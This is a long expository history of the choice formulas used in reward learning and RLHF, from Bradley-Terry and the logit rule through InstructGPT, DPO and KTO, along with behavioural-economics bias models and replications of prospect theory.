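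Once every signal has a probability, a robot can combine them by multiplying the probabilities. It can also calculate which kind of question would teach it the most. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were better for refining the result.

The multiplication assumes that the same reward lies behind every kind of response. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers are a counterexample, because they tended to choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A robot that learned from both the choices and the prices would infer a compromise that might match neither. Jeon and colleagues acknowledged a related danger, that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

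Their paper cites Bradley and Terry, Luce, and Robin Plackett for the logit rule's use in economics, though Luce was a psychologist and the other three were statisticians.

### From robots to text

Christiano and others at OpenAI had meanwhile started using the method on language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four continuations of a text and asked for the best. They fitted the reward model with the logit rule for four options:

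P(A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C) + exp(r_D)).

Offering four options made better use of the time a labeler spent reading each prompt. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which could have provided more information per answer. But good labelers often used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model changed. When most ratings were 7 or 8, careless labelers could also pass the quality checks with simple strategies. Economists in the 1930s gave up measuring utility on an absolute scale for more theoretical reasons, but the practical difficulty is much the same.

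Ziegler and colleagues cited Christiano's paper for their approach but dropped its assumption that 10 percent of answers are random. They used the plain formula, as did the later papers that led to chatbots. Labelers had not become more reliable. On the two tasks where Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement, labelers agreed with one another and with the researchers between 38 and 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random picking. The researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time.

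When the task was to change a text's style, 5,000 answers were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's at least 86 percent of the time. Summarization went less well, because after 60,000 answers the model had learned mainly to copy. In its summaries of news articles, 98 percent of the sentences came straight from the source. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84 percent of news articles and 96 percent of Reddit posts.

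Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labelers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Labelers in a hurry could also check for copied sentences much faster than they could judge a summary. This kind of shortcut is a consistent habit, so fitting the formula attributes it to what people want rather than to the random term.

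Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by changing how they worked with labelers but kept the same assumptions about choice. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgments against the researchers' own. Labelers now compared two summaries at a time and made 64,832 comparisons in total. They agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. After an adjustment for length, which lowered the figure by about 5 points, people still preferred the best model's summaries to human-written ones about 65 percent of the time.

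This was probably the right response to the copying problem, since no choice formula could have recovered a judgment that labelers weren't making. But it taught the labelers to apply the researchers' standard, so their answers measured how well a summary met that standard more than what they would have liked to read.

Stiennon and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss but didn't cite Bradley and Terry. They credited their reward modelling to "learning to rank", a branch of search engine research that trains programs to order results, and cited a 2011 textbook by Tie-Yan Liu.

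In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues credited the formula to Stiennon's paper. They hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for some 33,000 prompts. When they shuffled all the pairs from these rankings together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern, because pairs from the same ranking were too closely related. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but a labeler who picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on, makes only eight choices. The Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Luce's rule to rankings, represents a ranking as those eight choices. Ouyang and colleagues kept the 36 pairs but processed all the pairs from each ranking together, which stopped the overfitting and required less computation.

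InstructGPT's results gave developers little reason to question the formula. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 percent of the time. Its reinforcement learning run used less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3's original training required.

### Dropping the reward model and keeping the formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, DPO, starts from the OpenAI groups' goal of earning a high reward while staying close to the original model. Here p(A) is the probability that the trained model gives answer A, p₀(A) is the original model's probability of giving it, and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

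1. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is p(A) = p₀(A) × exp(r_A / τ) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt sum to 1. This is the logit rule again, weighted by how likely each answer was to begin with.
2. Solving for the reward gives r_A = τ × log(p(A) / p₀(A)) + τ × log(Z).
3. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only r_A - r_B. Since Z is the same for every answer to the prompt, it cancels:

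P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-τ × (log(p(A) / p₀(A)) - log(p(B) / p₀(B))))).

The developer can now adjust the language model directly until this formula fits the labelers' picks. With τ at 0.1, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a labeler prefers the first goldfish poem once training has raised the language model's probability of writing it, relative to the second, by a factor of about 22,000. Training can do this by raising the probability of each word in a hundred-word poem by about a tenth.

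Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the missing zero point doesn't matter here, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best model. In the bus engine problem, a similar freedom led to wrong predictions because an action's reward could include the value of the future states it led to. This problem doesn't arise when a chatbot gives one answer to one prompt, because no later state follows.

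In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than the usual method and was much simpler to run. It still depends entirely on Bradley and Terry's choice formula, so if labelers don't choose as the formula assumes, the error goes directly into the language model.

The sources that each group gave for its formula show how the link to the older literature came and went.

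| Work | What people did | Choice formula | Where the formula came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Compared two clips | Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Shepard, Elo |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Picked the best of four texts | Logit rule for four options | Christiano's paper |
| Jeon and colleagues, 2020 | Gave any kind of feedback | Logit rule over real or imagined options | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Plackett, several psychologists, and a derivation from entropy |
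| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Compared two summaries | Bradley-Terry | Research on ranking search results |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Ranked four to nine answers | Bradley-Terry on every pair | Stiennon's paper |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Compared two answers | Bradley-Terry, written in terms of the language model | Bradley and Terry, Plackett, Luce |

None of the four papers that OpenAI researchers wrote or co-wrote cites McFadden. Someone who followed InstructGPT's citations for its formula would reach work on search engines and find no sign that psychologists had argued about the same formula for sixty years. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, found that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning either. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path by which RLHF became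 reliable. That seems to explain why economists go uncited too, since each group built on the last system that had worked.

### What an econometrician would have added

Econometricians who fit choice models to survey data usually want to know how tastes differ between respondents. By 2000 they had standard methods for estimating a range of utilities across respondents, provided that each person answers several questions. InstructGPT's labelers answered many, but the reward model fitted one scale of utilities to all of them. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether that scale applied to other people by dividing the labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward model predicted 69.6 percent of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers whose choices it had been trained on. The small drop suggests that the labelers had broadly similar tastes,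 though OpenAI had selected all of them with the same screening test.

Many economic surveys also let people choose neither option. A shopper who would buy neither product values each at less than its price, which gives the scale a meaningful zero. The basic RLHF comparison has no such option, so a labeler who hates both poems can produce the same data as one who loves both. OpenAI set the average score of human-written answers to zero. This is a useful reference point, but it doesn't show which answers people would rather not have received.

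McFadden could give a standard error of 2.5 points for his BART forecast. A reward model normally gives a score with no margin of error, so a guess about an unfamiliar kind of answer looks the same as a score backed by thousands of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues came closest to fixing this by training several networks on different samples of the data. They used disagreement between the networks to decide which clips to ask about, although on some tasks this worked worse than picking clips at random. The language model papers relied mainly on the penalty for moving away from the original model, with distance from familiar text serving as a rough substitute for uncertainty.

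Econometricians also test whether the formula fits. Jerry Hausman and McFadden published a test in 1984 that re-estimates a logit model with some options removed and checks whether the utilities change. Reward modellers usually report accuracy on comparisons held back from training, which is hard to interpret. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and the reward model correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by labelers represented in its training data. Suppose 45 percent of pairs have an obvious winner and the rest are coin flips. Two labelers would then agree about 73 percent of the time, no model could predict their choices more accurately than that, and the reward model would be almost as accurate as possible. If all pairs are equally difficult instead, the same agreement rate implies that a perfect predictor would be right 84 percent of the time,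 so the reward model could still improve considerably. Several labels on each pair would help distinguish these cases, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one.

Some of the reasons for these omissions are documented. Ouyang and colleagues collected one label per comparison to save money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. That was already more than the $25 of computing for an Atari experiment, so labeling every pair several times would have made human labor by far the largest expense. Reinforcement learning also needs one number for each output, so differing opinions have to be combined at some point.

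The size of the networks is probably another reason. McFadden's model had a handful of weights, each with a meaning, such as the value of a minute's travel time. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion, and nobody needs a standard error for any one of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that if the developer holds most of the network fixed and fits only its last layer, reward modelling becomes logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. Even then, the models it lists have between 768 and 12,288 features.

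Developers also had a different purpose. Lambert and colleagues say a reward model is usually considered good if it is good for the downstream task. That standard is reasonable for someone who can train a chatbot and see whether people like it. McFadden could not test a railway this way. The standard works less well if the people who judge the chatbot share the habits of the labelers who trained it. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labelers, and their copied summaries show why. Liu and colleagues list differences between respondents, measures of uncertainty and the design of comparisons as research priorities for RLHF in 2026, all of which econometricians have long studied.

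### How much training still depends on human comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook published in August 2026, explains that pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit easily into probabilistic choice models. So researchers use the Bradley-Terry formula partly because it suits the comparisons they have, but the formula also influences them to collect data in that form.

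Human comparisons now have two main alternatives. With AI feedback, people write instructions about what makes a good answer, and a language model compares the answers. The same formula can be applied to these comparisons, but its random term then describes the model's inconsistency, and human preferences enter only through the instructions and the judging model's earlier training. With automatically checked rewards, a program verifies a mathematical answer or runs code and returns a score, so there is no choice to model.

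Some human comparisons are between a right and a wrong answer, so a theory of taste never fit them well. PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of chatbots, includes a pair of answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. One chatbot answered Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa. Training a reward model on this pair treats the labeler's pick as a preference between two texts, although a checker with an up-to-date list of presidents could mark one of them wrong.

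Human comparisons almost certainly matter less to ChatGPT, whose reward signals now come from various sources, than they did to InstructGPT, but public evidence doesn't show how much less. Textbooks and surveys from 2026 describe all three methods but not how leading developers divide training between them. Even a precise count of human labels would be hard to interpret, because a developer can use a small set to train a reward model that then scores millions of answers. Automatic checkers have made the least difference to questions like the one about the goldfish poems, where a developer still needs a person's judgment or a model's imitation of it.

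## Behavioural economics as a model of the human teacher, 2015 to 2026

Developers who depend on people's judgments could try to correct for predictable mistakes in those judgments. Behavioural economists, who study how real decisions depart from the standard theory, had described many such mistakes in formulas. From 2015, reward learning researchers began to build some of these formulas into their models of the person. A system using such a model can treat a choice that looks poor as the result of a known bias and correct for it, instead of treating the choice as random noise or a sign of odd tastes.

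### Prospect theory

The best-known of these formulas belong to prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version has two parts. The value function treats each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what the person has now:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(-x) = -2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x.

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, which means that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. (Later researchers have disputed how general it is.) The weighting function replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

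w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 - p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1 percent chance of a gain gets a weight of 5.5 percent, and a 99 percent chance gets 91 percent, so people make too much of long shots and too little of near-certainties. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers by asking people what certain sum was worth as much to them as each of a series of gambles. The numbers are medians, and individuals varied.

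Take an even chance of winning or losing $100.

1. Winning $100 has a value of 57.5, and losing $100 has a value of -129.5.
2. The 50 percent chance of winning gets a weight of 0.421, and the 50 percent chance of losing gets 0.454.
3. The gamble is worth 0.421 × 57.5 - 0.454 × 129.5, or about -34.6.

The gamble breaks even on average, but to this person it is as bad as losing $22 for certain. They would accept it only if the prize rose to about $274. Nearly all of the reluctance comes from loss aversion, since the total would still be -36 with undistorted probabilities. A robot that models people as maximising their average winnings, with logit noise, would predict that they accept the gamble half the time, whatever the value of β.

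### Robots and risky choices

In 2017, Anirudha Majumdar and three colleagues brought attitudes to risk into IRL using coherent risk models, a family of models from finance that give extra weight to bad outcomes. One such model scores a plan by the average of its worst 10 percent of results. Unlike prospect theory, these models have no reference point. They can describe people who are neutral or cautious about risk, but not people who seek it out, such as lottery players.

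*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) used the whole of prospect theory. The robot calculates the prospect-theory value of each action a person could take and puts those values into the logit choice rule. In the first study, 30 people online imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car late. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most people stopped even when the light turned red only 5 percent of the time, although accelerating then had the higher expected reward. The ordinary logit rule cannot reproduce this at any β, because it always predicts that people will choose the better option at least half the time. When the expected rewards were far apart, people chose the better option 93 percent of the time, so attitudes to risk seem to matter mainly in close decisions.

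In the second study, a robot arm helped people stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it averaged 21. In the laboratory, ten people built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. A robot using the ordinary logit rule predicted they would build the unstable tower and kept reaching for cups the person wanted. People finished significantly faster with the prospect-theory robot.

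The studies are good evidence against the ordinary logit rule, but much weaker evidence for prospect theory. With the 1992 parameter estimates, prospect theory gives the unstable tower a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, because the weighting function raises the 20 percent chance of success to 26 percent. It therefore wrongly predicts a preference for the unstable tower. Kwon and colleagues got the right prediction by fitting the parameters to their participants' choices, and they scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to. Their version has up to six adjustable parameters and the logit rule has one, so a better fit was to be expected. They acknowledge that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce.

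The robot also had to be given the rewards and probabilities in advance. It used the rewards to learn about a bias, whereas a reward learner has to work them out.

### Temptation, ignorance and inattention

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer biases and preferences together. One of the biases they modelled was hyperbolic discounting, in which a person values a reward d days away at its amount divided by 1 + k × d. With k = 1, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes their mind on the thirtieth day.

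They applied this to someone walking through a small town to get lunch. A "naive" walker sets out for the vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop. The walker might also have false beliefs, for example that a closed noodle shop is open. The program calculates how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise is, given the route.

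In one test, the walker ended up at the donut shop on two days and took the detour to the cafe on a third. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model gives a 59 percent probability that the walker prefers the cafe.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. Given evidence that the walker liked the cafe and knew the town, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation. Another 71 people, without that evidence, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. When 50 people saw the three lunches, 54 percent of their judgments favoured the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The experiments show that people explain behaviour by temptation and ignorance, but not that the program found the right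 preferences, because the walker was fictional. Evans and colleagues said the field needed a better standard than other people's guesses.

People can also choose badly because paying attention takes effort. In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims pioneered, people decide how much attention to pay by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the effort of getting information. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, applied the theory to groups of about 3,500 viewers. In their model, viewers get a noisy impression of how popular a video is and then decide whether to comment and how to rate it. For each group, the researchers tested whether any utility function, combined with some measure of the effort of paying attention, could explain the behaviour.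 They found such an explanation for most groups, and viewers preferred to comment on videos that seemed popular.

This is a revealed preference test in the tradition of Samuelson and Houthakker, so Sen's objections apply to it. Viewers who comment out of habit could pass the test, and a group can behave like one consistent person even if its members are inconsistent. Hoiles and colleagues suggest that companies could use the results to increase views and revenue, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether commenting benefits the viewers.

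### Judging decisions instead of results

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked what people compare when they watch two clips of a robot. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people compare the total reward in each clip, and nearly everyone after them assumed the same. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total -2, so the standard formula predicts that people will choose each equally often, although most people would surely prefer the first.

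Knox and colleagues replaced the total with regret, the amount by which the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = V(start) - (rewards in the clip + V(end)).

V is the best total the robot could still earn from that point. The first clip has a regret of -5 - (-2 - 3) = 0 and the second has -5 - (-2 - 7) = 4. Putting the difference into the logit rule gives a 98 percent chance that a person prefers the first clip. (Economists also have a regret theory, but it concerns the pain people expect to feel if they choose wrongly.)

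Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. If people judge by total reward, this can fail, for example when every clip shows a single step. They also collected real comparisons in a grid world, a simple map where the robot moves from square to square. The regret formula predicted these preferences better than the total-reward formula did, and it led to better policies.

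The regret formula assumes that people can recognise good behaviour. That is reasonable on a small map, but less so for a beginner watching a chess grandmaster. It also assumes that people judge the decision and ignore luck, so they would consider buying a lottery ticket a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the researcher asks.

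The two formulas agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete chatbot answers to one prompt meet all three conditions, so the correction makes no difference to ordinary RLHF on single answers, though it does matter for robots.

### When the model of the person is wrong

A bias model helps only if the person has that bias. In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans gave an example in which the choice of model changes what an observer infers. Someone has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last day, and the observer wants to infer how much finishing it is worth to the writer. A rational person would write it on the first day or never. After six days of procrastination, an observer who models the writer as noisily rational is therefore very confident that the paper is worth less to the writer than the effort of writing it.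 An observer whose model allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of this.

Steinhardt and Evans also noted that a model can predict accurately from the wrong explanation. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model based on the true explanation could predict all of them, but small errors in its details might bring it below 99 percent. This is a problem for much of the work on bias models, including Kwon's, in which researchers judge a model mainly by how well it predicts behaviour.

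Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Harold Zurcher's engine replacements, for example, fit all of these accounts:

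| What Zurcher wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Low costs | Fairly well, with some biases |
| High costs | In reverse, so that he does badly by his own goal |
| To do exactly what he does | By taking whatever action is most rewarding at once |
| Nothing in particular | By following a fixed routine |

Observing the same person in a second environment made the economists' identification problem easier, but it doesn't help tell these accounts apart, because each can match what Zurcher does in every environment.

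The usual response to contrived explanations is to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. The last two accounts are about as simple as any explanation can be, since they need little more than a description of the behaviour. The second is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the goal and the planning. Simplicity therefore cannot rule out the idea that people want the opposite of what they seem to want. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the sensible account is more complicated than the contrived ones, because it has to specify each bias.

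The theorem applies to an observer who has only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. If the observer also assumes that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, the second account can be ruled out. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people rely on them whenever they judge one another. The observer can't infer these assumptions from behaviour alone, and they can be controversial. Allais and Savage, for example, disagreed about whether the same choices between gambles contained a mistake.

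### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much an observer has to assume about a demonstrator's biases. On small maps, they simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, each with and without random noise. They then trained a neural network to infer both how the demonstrator planned and what reward it was pursuing. The table shows the average share of the available reward that a machine earned by pursuing the inferred reward.

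| How the network models the demonstrator | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumes the logit rule | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner with no such help | 2.6% |

The result in the last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The two successful methods each needed more than the demonstrators' behaviour. One assumed that demonstrators were close to rational, and the other used 7,000 demonstrations whose rewards the researchers already knew.

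Learning the biases gained 7 to 10 points over assuming the logit rule, but the network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, replacing the network with an exact planning method raised the result from about 87 to 98 percent. With an overconfident demonstrator, the exact method still reached 97.5 percent despite modelling the demonstrator as rational, but its result fell to 8.7 percent when the demonstrator's choices were also noisy. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

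Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one, as long as the machine has the right model of the bias. In one simulation, a driver merging into traffic had one of four possible reward functions. A driver who planned far ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the machine gave the true one a probability of about 25 percent, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only a short way ahead and cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. Because that behaviour depended on the reward, the probability rose to about 50 percent.

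In the main simulations, every bias except one improved the machine's inference at some strength. The exception was a version of prospect theory that compresses large rewards and magnifies losses but leaves probabilities unchanged. When the machine wrongly assumed the logit rule, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. It often did well enough when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength.

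Chan and colleagues used simulated people because checking an inference about a real person would require knowing that person's true reward, and any way of finding it out would rest on its own assumptions about bias. Their result therefore shows how much a correct model of human choice would help in inferring rewards, but not how to obtain such a model.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) requires the researcher to define ideal behaviour. The program then estimates how a real decision-maker departs from it, for example through overly optimistic beliefs. This seems well suited to fields like medicine, where there may already be guidelines for what doctors should do, but it is less useful to a developer who doesn't know what users want.

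### What KTO kept of prospect theory

The import with the most famous name in its title estimates nobody's biases. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a way to train language models on single answers that people have marked as good or bad. Like DPO, it needs no separate reward model. It starts from the same log ratio as DPO, r = log(p(A) / p₀(A)), which rises as training makes answer A more likely. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the trained model would give. The value of an answer is then

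λ_good × 1 / (1 + exp(-b × (r - z))) if it is marked good

λ_bad × 1 / (1 + exp(-b × (z - r))) if it is marked bad,

where b sets the steepness of the curve and the two λs set how much good and bad answers count. Training adjusts the model to raise the total value.

| | Prospect theory, 1992 | KTO, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What has value | Money won or lost | Change in the log probability of an answer |
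| Reference point | Usually what the person has now | The model's average change |
| Shape of the curve | Power of 0.88 on each side | Logistic S-curve |
| Weight on losses relative to gains | 2.25 | 1 by default |
| Probability weighting | Yes | None |
| What people do | Price gambles | Mark answers good or bad |

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function because it made training numerically unstable. They left out probability weighting because people don't see the full range of answers a model might give. Their method doesn't involve gambles either. The paper uses one only to illustrate loss aversion, and it gives the average payoff as $80 when it should be $92, but this error doesn't affect the method.

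KTO keeps the reference point and the S-shaped curve from prospect theory, and both helped in tests. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for DPO. KTO's score fell to 49.5 percent without the reference point, and to 42.0 percent with a straight line instead of the curve.

The curve may help for reasons that have little to do with psychology. In prospect theory, it flattens because people are less sensitive to differences between large losses than between small ones. In KTO, the flat parts mean that an answer whose score strongly contradicts its label has almost no effect on training. If b × (r - z) is -5 for an answer marked good, the slope of the curve is 0.007, compared with a maximum of 0.25. Many such labels are probably mistakes, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that limiting their influence is one reason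 KTO works. Christiano's 10 percent assumption has a similar effect.

Loss aversion worked less well. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made bad answers count twice as much as good ones, a ratio close to the 1992 estimate, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5 percent. They recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, though they think weighting bad answers more heavily might suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

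They also argued that DPO and other successful methods work partly because they already contain human-like biases. But their definition of a "human-aware" loss covers a wide range of formulas that compare a reward with a reference point, including some without prospect theory's S-shaped curve. As evidence, they compared two methods that met the definition with two that didn't, and found a statistically significant difference only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. They noted that "human-aware" doesn't imply full awareness of human behaviour.

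KTO is also not really a model of the person giving feedback. It doesn't predict which answers people will mark as good, and the gains and losses in its formula are changes in log probability, which labelers don't see.

Other researchers have adopted KTO. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extends it to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factually accurate. *MR-Align* mentions prospect theory, but the practical advantages it describes are that KTO needs only one labelled answer at a time and works with unequal numbers of good and bad answers.

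KTO is in use, at least among researchers, but the bias models have been built and tested without changing ordinary training. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described both IRL and its counterpart in economics as inferring preferences by assuming that people are rational.

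## Which behavioural findings replicated and whether reward learning took notice, 2011 to 2026

Researchers who build a human bias into a reward learning system rely on earlier experiments to show that people have it. For prospect theory, the main experiments date from 1979 and 1992. Since about 2011, psychologists and economists have repeated many well-known experiments, usually with more people, and some famous effects have not replicated. The main patterns of prospect theory have replicated, but the numbers in its formulas look less reliable, and researchers disagree about whether the patterns reflect what people want.

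### What a failed replication shows

If a second team repeats an experiment and finds no effect, the first result may have been a fluke. But the second team may have missed a real effect by chance, or the effect may depend on something that differed between the two studies, such as the country or the wording of the questions. A large second study is less likely to miss a real effect by chance, but it doesn't rule out that such a difference mattered.

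An effect can also be real but smaller than the first study suggested. Suppose 55 percent of people prefer gamble A to gamble B, and a researcher asks 70 of them. At least 44 people, or 63 percent, must choose A for the preference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. That happens about one time in nine. If journals publish only significant results, readers will see figures of 63 percent or more, and a later study of 4,000 people will find about 55. The later study replicates the direction of the effect but not its size, which is a problem for reward learning because its formulas depend on the size.

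A successful replication shows that the same procedure gives the same result again, but not why people behave that way.

### Prospect theory in 19 countries

For their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between pairs of gambles. Between 64 and 141 people answered each question. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues put 17 of the 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They updated the sums of money and had everyone answer every question, but otherwise kept the original method.

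The 1979 study found a clear preference on 16 of the 17 questions. When Ruggeri and colleagues combined all the countries, they found the same preference on 15 of those 16. Within single countries, 81 percent of the results replicated. The effects were smaller the second time in 77 percent of cases.

The stronger evidence against expected utility comes from pairs of questions, because the theory rules out certain combinations of answers, as it does for Allais's gambles. Ruggeri and colleagues examined 13 pairs, which test six effects, and 12 of the pairs replicated in the combined data.

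| Effect | What people tend to do | Where it replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff | All 19 countries |
| Small probabilities | Care more about a rise from 1 to 2 percent than from 51 to 52 | All 19 countries |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes look like losses instead of gains | All 19 countries |
| Isolation | Choose differently when the same gamble comes in stages | All 19 countries |
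| Magnitude | Care more about $200 over $100 than about $1,200 over $1,100 | All 19 countries |
| Reflection | Reverse their preference when every gain becomes an equal loss | 73 percent of tests |

Five pairs of problems test the reflection effect. The effect replicated in every country for two pairs, and in 84, 63 and 16 percent of countries for the other three. In the weakest pair, people split almost evenly between the two gambles for both gains and losses, so there was no preference to reverse.

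About a quarter of the participants were paid. Among them, one reflection pair showed the opposite of the expected effect and another showed no significant effect, while all 13 pairs replicated among the people the researchers had recruited directly. Ruggeri and colleagues left the explanation to a later paper. The difference could matter to reward learning because the people who give feedback are often paid online workers.

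Prospect theory could account for 91 percent of the choices and expected utility for about 44 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to expected utility, since any choices that fit it also fit some version of prospect theory. Still, 47 percent of the choices fit only prospect theory.

These results are about groups. An earlier study by Millroth and colleagues looked at nine of the supposedly irrational patterns and found that nobody showed all nine and that the most common number per person was two. In Ruggeri and colleagues' data, the most common number was five of 13. A robot that works with one person could therefore go wrong by assuming that this person has every bias the majority has.

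Ruggeri and colleagues cautioned that their findings didn't amount to saying "that prospect theory is a fact", and that their study could not distinguish loss aversion from rival explanations such as a preference for the status quo.

### Lotteries without risk

If a person overvalues long shots, a machine acting for them must determine whether they enjoy long shots or misjudge them. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to find out by removing the risk from the choices.

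Participants saw a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 that each contained $25 and 10 that were empty, and reported how much the set was worth to them. In the lottery version, they would get the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they would get the average of all the boxes, here $22.50, for certain. The mirror involved no risk, so attitudes to risk could not justify valuing it at more or less than $22.50.

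The 673 participants valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. In both, they overvalued sets with a few $25 boxes and undervalued sets with many, which prospect theory would explain by how people weight probabilities. They also behaved as if they were loss averse when valuing mirrors in which they could not lose anything. The participants who made the largest errors with mirrors also tended to give lotteries values furthest from their average payoff.

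Oprea concluded that much of the classic pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated object is worth. On that view, policymakers should not treat the pattern as a preference to respect, and a machine acting on someone's behalf should correct for it.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in a comment and attributed the paper's results to a confusing experiment. They found that 75 percent of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25 percent, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of participants gave incoherent answers, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. For example, some valued a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of the same amount.

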